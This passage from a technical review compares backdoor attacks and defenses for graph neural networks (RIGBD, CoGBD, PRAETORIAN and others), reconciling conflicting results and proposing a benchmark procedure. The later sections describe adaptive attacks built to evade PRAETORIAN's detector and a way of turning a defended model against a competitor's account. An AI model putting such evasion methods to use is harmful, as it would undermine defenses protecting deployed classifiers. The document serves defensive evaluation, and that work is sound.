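$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in V_F} \ell\big(f(G_F, i),\, y_i\big) \;-\; \sum_{c} \sum_{i \in P_c} \ell\big(f(G_T, i),\, c\big),$$

where $G_F$ is the graph without suspects, $V_F$ its nodes, $G_T$ the poisoned graph, and $P_c$ the suspected victims and trigger nodes for target class $c$. Unlike RIGBD, PRAETORIAN trains against the trigger nodes as well as the victims.

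Yang and colleagues' main comparison has no feature-trigger attack, so a benchmark should run PRAETORIAN against SPEAR. Their argument assumes that a trigger has nodes of its own, and both of PRAETORIAN's scores are designed to detect those nodes. SPEAR alters a victim node's features, which should make them hard to predict from its neighbors and so lower its internal-correlation score. The external-influence score measures only a node's effect on its neighbors, not the effect of its features on its own prediction.

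### Results against both trigger families

Of the papers that introduced RIGBD, DMGNN, CoGBD and PRAETORIAN, only Pan and Chen's May 2026 paper includes both subgraph and feature triggers in its main comparison. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR across Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv.

| Defense | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.72–100% | 98.83–99.63% | 96.61–99.98% | 92.84–100% |
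| RobustGCN | 86.86–100% | 88.19–94.93% | 96.58–100% | 90.77–100% |
| GNNGuard | 1.05–38.97% | 0–78.65% | 89.37–96.79% | 44.86–97.51% |
| Randomized smoothing | 38.71–52.99% | 27.05–50.55% | 47.01–97.31% | 83.31–96.78% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 0–50.68% | 0–79.07% | 50.65–99.65% | 20.00–97.12% |
| Prune | 0–21.88% | 92.73–100% | 0.16–91.67% | 95.38–99.56% |
| OD | 0–59.56% | 0–23.45% | 94.10–99.59% | 72.55–99.41% |
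| RIGBD | 0–9.74% | 0–13.21% | 0.02–12.40% | 62.28–99.99% |
| CoGBD | 0–0.89% | 0–2.88% | 0–0.06% | 0–7.27% |

RIGBD holds the success rate of every subgraph attack to 13.21% or less, but SPEAR still succeeds between 62.28% and 99.99% of the time. Prune fails against UGBA and OD fails against DPGBA, as the attacks' designers intended. CoGBD is the only defense that works against all four attacks, and its clean accuracy is never more than one point below the undefended GCN's. GNNGuard loses four to six points of clean accuracy on Cora. However, Pan and Chen both designed CoGBD and ran the comparison.

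The randomized smoothing results fit the earlier voting example, where a one-edge trigger got half the votes when the defender deleted half the edges. On Cora and Pubmed, GTA and UGBA had ASRs between 49.30% and 52.99%. SPEAR's trigger has no edge to delete, and its ASR stayed above 83%.

Prune's result against DPGBA on OGB-arxiv is 0.16%, much lower than the 90.47% that Zhang, Lin and colleagues report and the 88.9% that Sui and colleagues report. Either the low result or the high ones could be correct for a particular setup. Pan and Chen's DPGBA trigger nodes fit their neighbors poorly on this graph, so a similarity threshold should remove most of their edges. Different generator settings or a lower threshold could leave those edges in place. A benchmark should report the shares of trigger edges and clean edges that Prune deletes.

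CoGBD's lowest ASRs are lower than a clean model's would be. A clean GCN misclassifies about 15% of Pubmed's nodes, and if its mistakes split evenly between the two wrong classes, it would assign about 7% of the nodes outside the target class to that class even without an attack. CoGBD's reported ASR against DPGBA is 0.00%. The negative term in its loss has apparently trained the model to avoid predicting the target class for nodes with a trigger.

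That could give the attacker a new use for the trigger. If the target class is "genuine", attaching the trigger to a competitor's genuine account might make the defended model classify it as fake. RIGBD and PRAETORIAN use similar negative terms and could have the same weakness. To test for it, a benchmark can attach triggers to test nodes that belong to the target class and count how many predictions change to another class.

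### Defenses for whole graphs

There is less evidence for graph classification. The papers on RIGBD, DMGNN, CoGBD and PRAETORIAN all test node classification. Yang and colleagues leave out graph-level defenses because they look for poisoned graphs rather than poisoned nodes, and Sui and colleagues leave graph classification for future work. GraphNAD and randomized subsampling apply to whole graphs, but both adapt ideas developed for images.

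One approach that uses the graph's structure is to explain the model's predictions on its own training data. Sui and colleagues mention detectors of this kind and point out that they identify poisoned examples without removing the backdoor. In a simple version, the defender runs GNNExplainer on each training graph $G$ with label $y$, takes the most important subgraph $S$ and computes

$$d(G) = f(G)_y - f(G \setminus S)_y,$$

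the drop in the probability of the label when $S$ is missing. In a poisoned graph, the trigger is the main reason for the false label, so $d(G)$ should be large and the prediction should return to the original class.

Some clean graphs would also score high. A molecule may be toxic because of one small group of atoms, and deleting that group would change the prediction just as deleting a trigger would. The defender could look instead for a subgraph that recurs among the high-scoring graphs. That might catch SBA's fixed trigger but would probably miss GTA's triggers, which vary from graph to graph. In clean-label attacks, deleting the trigger changes the prediction less, because the rest of the graph still supports the label.

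Defenses for node classification don't transfer easily to whole graphs. An attack that overwrites edges adds no nodes for OD to find. On molecules, where the features are atom types, such an attack also leaves every feature unchanged, so CoGBD would have to rely on the altered neighborhoods alone. When an attacker attaches a trigger by one edge, RIGBD's test no longer has a basis, because pooling includes the trigger's nodes even if that edge is removed.

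RIGBD's assumption that clean predictions stay stable also depends on averaging. The average over a node's neighbors stays about the same when half of them are dropped, but GIN's sum falls by about half. Adaptations of RIGBD to whole graphs should therefore run detection with a GCN, even if the final model is a GIN.

A benchmark for graph classification could run the simple explanation-based detector on SBA, GTA and a clean-label attack, and include Mutagenicity among the datasets because its important groups of atoms can cause false alarms. It should report the detector's precision and recall over the training graphs, then retrain without the flagged graphs and measure the ASR again. If 5% of the graphs are poisoned, a detector that finds all of them but also flags 10% of the clean ones has a precision of only about 34%. Retraining would show how much removing those clean graphs lowers accuracy.

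## Checking whether a defense result holds

In May 2026, two research groups reported opposite results for RIGBD, a defense that looks for poisoned nodes by dropping edges at random. Against GTA on OGB-arxiv, Pan and Chen measured an ASR of 0.00% after the defense, and Yang and colleagues measured 94.64%. They disagree on most of the other combinations of attack and dataset they both tested. The table also includes the figures that Zhang, Lin and colleagues published when they introduced RIGBD.

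| Graph | Attack | RIGBD paper | CoGBD paper | PRAETORIAN paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GTA | 0.00% | 9.74% | 57.69% |
| Cora | UGBA | 0.01% | 13.21% | 92.53% |
| Cora | DPGBA | 0.01% | 12.40% | 75.48% |
| Pubmed | GTA | 0.01% | 2.30% | 77.85% |
| Pubmed | UGBA | 0.01% | 11.76% | 95.48% |
| Pubmed | DPGBA | 0.03% | 1.61% | 95.88% |
| Flickr | GTA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 44.66% |
| Flickr | UGBA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
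| Flickr | DPGBA | 0.00% | 9.81% | 85.66% |
| OGB-arxiv | GTA | 0.01% | 0.00% | 94.64% |
| OGB-arxiv | UGBA | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OGB-arxiv | DPGBA | 0.00% | 0.02% | 61.48% |
| Average | | 0.01% | 5.07% | 65.11% |

All three groups used three-node triggers and an 80/20 split, and all three averaged over five runs.

### Looking for the cause

Yang and colleagues used 10 victims on Cora and 40 on Pubmed, while the other groups used 40 and 160. This could matter a lot, because RIGBD did far worse with 10 victims than with 40 in their separate UGBA test, although a pruning threshold also changed in that test. But all three groups used 160 victims on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv, and the results in the two 2026 papers still differ by 45 to 95 points in four of the six rows.

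Attack strength doesn't explain the gap either. Without a defense, GTA reached 93.68% on OGB-arxiv for Yang and colleagues and 92.72% for Pan and Chen. It reached only 75.34% for Zhang, Lin and colleagues, so their result on that graph comes from an easier test.

Two attacks with equal success rates can have differently built triggers. Yang and colleagues suggest that RIGBD fails when a trigger has many redundant edges, because the edges that survive random dropping keep the prediction stable. Their own results don't fit this explanation. They report that GTA effectively uses one trigger node per victim on OGB-arxiv, which should be the easiest case for RIGBD, but RIGBD did worst there. It did better against DPGBA, which joins each victim to its trigger by three edges. They also describe RIGBD as effective at high budgets and brittle at low ones, but their explanation implies that it fails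 at high budgets.

Clean accuracy may be a better clue. On Pubmed, RIGBD lowered it by 2.4 to 6.5 points in Yang and colleagues' tests, but by at most 0.6 points in Pan and Chen's. If RIGBD had found no victims, accuracy should have stayed about the same. A loss of accuracy with the backdoor still in place suggests that RIGBD was training against clean nodes. A single clean node at the top of RIGBD's list can make it choose the wrong target class, and because its penalty on suspects is unbounded, even a few wrong suspects could lower accuracy. Recording which class RIGBD chose in each run would test this explanation.

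RIGBD would then either work or fail completely in a given run, and an average over five runs hides that. GTA's average ASR of 44.66% on Flickr, compared with 100% without a defense, could come from two runs where RIGBD failed and three where it mostly worked. Yang and colleagues give no error bars, so a reader can't tell.

### Tuning and where the defense applies

Yang and colleagues tuned each rival defense on a validation set, without using any information about test triggers. This may have put the rivals at a disadvantage, though Yang and colleagues call it favorable to them. If the validation nodes carry no triggers, validation accuracy doesn't measure whether a setting removes the backdoor, and choosing settings by it favors those that change the model as little as possible. For example, CoGBD's parameter $\lambda$ controls how strongly it trains against suspects, and Pan and Chen found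 that raising it lowers both ASR and clean accuracy. Someone who chose $\lambda$ by validation accuracy alone would set it close to zero and conclude that CoGBD doesn't work.

Pan and Chen list 9 values each for two of CoGBD's parameters, 10 for a third and 11 for $\lambda$, which makes 8,910 combinations, but they don't say how they picked among them. They recommend values of $\lambda$ after looking at the attack success rate, which a real defender can't measure. They don't describe a comparable search for the rival defenses.

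Published results for GNNGuard disagree about as much as those for RIGBD. Against UGBA on Pubmed, Yang and colleagues report 8.26%, Pan and Chen 19.95%, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues 98.97%. Against DPGBA on the same graph, the figures are 12.87%, 96.08% and 44.12%, in the same order. No group consistently reports worse results for GNNGuard, so the disagreement more likely arises because these defenses are very sensitive to setup details.

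The results for Prune and OD may differ because Yang and colleagues applied both defenses only during training. GTA then had an ASR of 98.49% against OD on Cora, compared with 0.04% in the tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. The restriction is reasonable for comparing training methods, but it makes OD look weaker than it would be in use. It can't explain the RIGBD results, because RIGBD works only during training.

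A low ASR alone does not show that a defense works. In the same experiments, OD and Prune both had an ASR of 0.00% against GTA on OGB-arxiv, but clean accuracy fell from 62.66% without a defense to below 39%. The model had probably seen almost no GTA triggers in training, so their extreme features distorted its predictions at test time, including those for nearby clean nodes. An ASR of zero means only that the model assigned no triggered nodes to the target class, and it may have assigned them to other wrong classes.

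Running each group's version of RIGBD on the poisoned graphs from both 2026 papers would show where the RIGBD gap comes from. If the ASR depends on which graph is used, the triggers differ in a way that the undefended ASR doesn't show. If it depends on the code, the cause is the implementation or its settings.

### Each group's own defense comes first

Over the 12 combinations in the table, CoGBD has an average ASR of 0.41% in its designers' comparison, and PRAETORIAN has 0.64% in its own designers' comparison. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ranked their defense, RIGBD, first, and Sui and colleagues ranked theirs, DMGNN, first. Designers can get such results without being dishonest. They know how to configure their own method and tend to test the conditions they built it for, and a defense that loses its own comparison probably doesn't get published.

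CoGBD and PRAETORIAN appeared in the same month, and neither paper tests the other's defense. Their results can't be combined into a ranking, because the results they report for RIGBD, the obvious reference point, differ by 60 points.

### PRAETORIAN's results

Yang and colleagues tested PRAETORIAN against SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on the four usual graphs. It lowered the average ASR from 85.01% to 0.55%, and the worst result was 3.67%, for UGBA on Pubmed. Clean accuracy averaged 68.83%, 0.62 points below that of a GCN trained on clean graphs. The loss was much larger under GTA on Cora, at 6.7 points, but the undefended model did slightly worse there, so the attack or its test triggers probably caused that loss.

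PRAETORIAN was also tested with only one of its two scores. With only the internal-correlation score, which is high for nodes that are easy to predict from their surroundings, GTA kept an ASR of 95.99% on OGB-arxiv. With only the external-influence score, which measures a node's effect on its neighbors' predictions, DPGBA kept an ASR of 92.65% on the same dataset. Each score therefore helps stop an attack that the other misses.

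The explanation for why they do so is less certain. Yang and colleagues argue that internal correlation misses single-node triggers, such as UGBA's on OGB-arxiv, and that external influence catches them. But in their results for that case, external influence found no victims and left an ASR of 99.06%, while internal correlation reduced it to 0.16%. UGBA's generator may have produced nearly the same node for many victims, and the autoencoder may then have memorized it.

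PRAETORIAN's results also depend on some of its design choices. On Pubmed, weighting the two scores equally instead of adaptively raised the ASR for DPGBA from 2.24% to 9.55%. On Cora, replacing the default GAT with a GCN raised the ASR for SBA from 0.09% to 9.33%.

### Finding the poisoned nodes is not enough

PRAETORIAN found 94.57% of the victims and 91.20% of the trigger nodes on average, and over 98% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. But when Yang and colleagues only deleted the flagged nodes and retrained normally, the average ASR was still 66.07%. The full method, which trains against the flagged nodes, brought it close to zero.

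The victims a defense misses can be enough to plant the backdoor again. Under DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, PRAETORIAN missed 13.45% of the 565 victims, or about 76 nodes. Pan and Chen found that DPGBA reaches an ASR of 93.69% on this graph with 113 victims. Some triggers also work on models trained without poisoned examples, as DPGBA's did on about a third of Cora's test nodes, so even detecting and deleting every victim wouldn't stop them.

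Other experiments in the two 2026 papers show how loosely detection and ASR are connected:

| Defense | Setting | Victims found | Trigger nodes found | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAETORIAN, deletion only | Average over all attacks and graphs | 94.57% | 91.20% | 66.07% |
| PRAETORIAN, full | Average over all attacks and graphs | 94.57% | 91.20% | 0.55% |
| PRAETORIAN, flagging the top 1% of nodes | Pubmed, average over attacks | 97.25% | 91.29% | 65.84% |
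| CoGBD, flagging 1% of nodes | UGBA on OGB-arxiv | 0.00% | 100% | 0.00% |
| CoGBD, flagging 10% of nodes | GTA on OGB-arxiv | 100% | 100% | 24.37% |

In the third row, only about a fifth of the nodes flagged as victims were real victims, so the defense trained against many correct labels. When CoGBD flagged 1% of nodes, it found none of UGBA's victims, but it cut off every trigger node, so no trigger was left to pair with the false labels. When it flagged 10%, it found everything GTA had planted but did worse, which Pan and Chen attribute to the clean nodes it flagged by mistake.

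Recall doesn't show whether a defense works, but recall and precision can help explain why one failed. To compare two detectors, a benchmark should follow both with the same training step and report the ASR of the final models.

### What PRAETORIAN's proof covers

Yang and colleagues support their defense with a theorem. They split the total change that a trigger causes in a victim's output into two parts:

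$$\Delta = \text{EI} + \text{IC}.$$

EI is the sum of the effects each part of the trigger has when alone in the graph, and IC is the remainder, the effect of the parts acting together. The theorem is that if $\|\Delta\| \ge \Theta$, then $\|\text{EI}\| \ge \Theta/2$ or $\|\text{IC}\| \ge \Theta/2$. This follows from the triangle inequality and holds for any split of $\Delta$ into two terms.

The proof doesn't show that PRAETORIAN's two scores will be high. In the running example, three trigger nodes with features $(0,\ 2)$ move $v$ by $(-0.45,\ 0.95)$. One of them alone moves it by $(-0.225,\ 0.475)$, so

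$$\text{EI} = 3 \cdot (-0.225,\ 0.475) = (-0.675,\ 1.425), \qquad \text{IC} = \Delta - \text{EI} = (0.225,\ -0.475).$$

EI is three times as large as IC. But the external-influence score would be fairly low for this trigger, because it is computed by hiding one node at a time while the other two stay in place. The internal-correlation score might still detect the trigger, though not because IC is large. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores only approximate EI and IC.

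The theorem also covers feature triggers, because a changed feature counts as part of a trigger, but the two scores are designed to detect trigger nodes. Evidence that PRAETORIAN is hard to evade therefore has to come from experiments.

### Attacks designed against PRAETORIAN

Yang and colleagues tested five kinds of adaptive attack. The table covers four of them.

| Attack | ASR without a defense | ASR with PRAETORIAN |
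|---|---|---|
| One trigger node, victims keep their true labels (DPGBA version) | 53.74% | 18.09% |
| The same, UGBA version | 92.18% | 6.76% |
| Trigger generator trained against PRAETORIAN's own model | 98.09% | 0.00% |
| Weakened triggers in training, full triggers at test time | 85.26% | 0.00% |
| Several target classes (DPGBA version) | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Several target classes (UGBA version) | 96.0% | 2.2% |

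**One-node clean-label triggers.** A single trigger node has no other trigger nodes to correlate with, and if its victim already belongs to the target class, hiding the trigger barely changes the prediction. With ten victims, PRAETORIAN found only 28% of them in the DPGBA version. The highest ASR that Yang and colleagues measured for this type of attack was 18.09%, and they present this as the most an attacker can achieve without losing clean accuracy. But the ASR after the defense rose as the number of victims fell, from 0.44% with 40 victims to 15.83% with 20 and 18.09% with 10, and they didn't test fewer than 10. Attacks designed for clean labels might also do better, but Yang and colleagues found no public code for any and adapted UGBA and DPGBA instead.

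The noisy-trigger attack starts from SBA and adds noise to the trigger features, with a standard deviation 30 times that of the original features, so that trigger nodes can't be predicted from one another. On Cora, its ASR after the defense exceeded 80% only with at least 80 victims or a very large trigger, and clean accuracy then fell by 10 points or more. On Pubmed, this took about 640 victims or 50 trigger nodes per victim, but the reported accuracy loss was only "at least 2%". The abstract's claim that high ASRs reduce clean accuracy by more than 10 points therefore doesn't hold on Pubmed.

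Part of the damage on Cora may again come from the triggers in the test graph, where 271 triggers of 40 nodes each add about 10,800 nodes to the original 542. An attacker who wants to change the prediction for one account would cause much less damage, but would still have to link dozens of new nodes to that account. The average Cora node has only about four neighbors, so counting edges would reveal the trigger.

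**Triggers trained against the defense.** When the attacker trained the trigger generator against a copy of PRAETORIAN's model, two of the three nodes in each trigger would have escaped detection, but the defense caught them through the third because it spreads scores along edges. An attacker could respond by penalizing the highest score in each trigger. The ASR was 0.00%, but the attack also reduced clean accuracy with the defense to 68.07%, about 15 points below that of a GCN trained and tested on clean data.

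Pan and Chen report no attacks designed with knowledge of CoGBD, so its low ASRs are for attackers who weren't trying to evade it.

### A procedure for judging a claimed defense

1. Reproduce a published result for every rival defense before testing a new one. For RIGBD, this could be the 0.01% against GTA on OGB-arxiv. If the result is far off, find out why before continuing. Publishing the poisoned graphs themselves would let other groups run their defenses on identical attacks.

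2. Give every defense the same number of tuning trials and the same rule for choosing among them, using only what a defender would know. A defender can get around the lack of test triggers by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the training graph and choosing the settings that remove it at the smallest cost in accuracy. The settings may then fit that kind of trigger too closely, so the planted trigger should differ from the attacks in the benchmark.

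3. Test subgraph and feature triggers, each with false and true labels, and include budgets small enough that the attack begins to fail. PRAETORIAN still needs a test against SPEAR, and CoGBD needs one against clean-label attacks.

4. Let someone other than the defense's designers attack it, with full access to the code. They should add the detector's score to the trigger generator's loss, confirm that the attack is strong without a defense, and report the best result over several attempts as well as the average.

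5. Run the defense on a graph with no backdoor. In this test, CoGBD changed clean accuracy by between −0.84 and +0.26 points. PRAETORIAN should flag nothing on such a graph, and a benchmark should count how often it flags nodes anyway. Yang and colleagues warn that hubs and nodes with unusual patterns could be flagged by mistake, so accuracy should also be broken down by class and by degree.

6. Measure how often the model gives triggered nodes their original labels, along with the ASR. This would test the objection of Sui and colleagues that RIGBD doesn't restore the victims' labels.

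7. Report running time and memory. On OGB-arxiv, PRAETORIAN took about 27 minutes and 10.7 GB of graphics memory, nearly all of the time for computing scores. Testing it on a grid of 25 combinations of trigger size and budget, with four attacks and five repetitions, would take more than nine days on one graphics card. RIGBD's detection step needs only one extra trained model and about 20 rounds of predictions, so a much larger grid is affordable.
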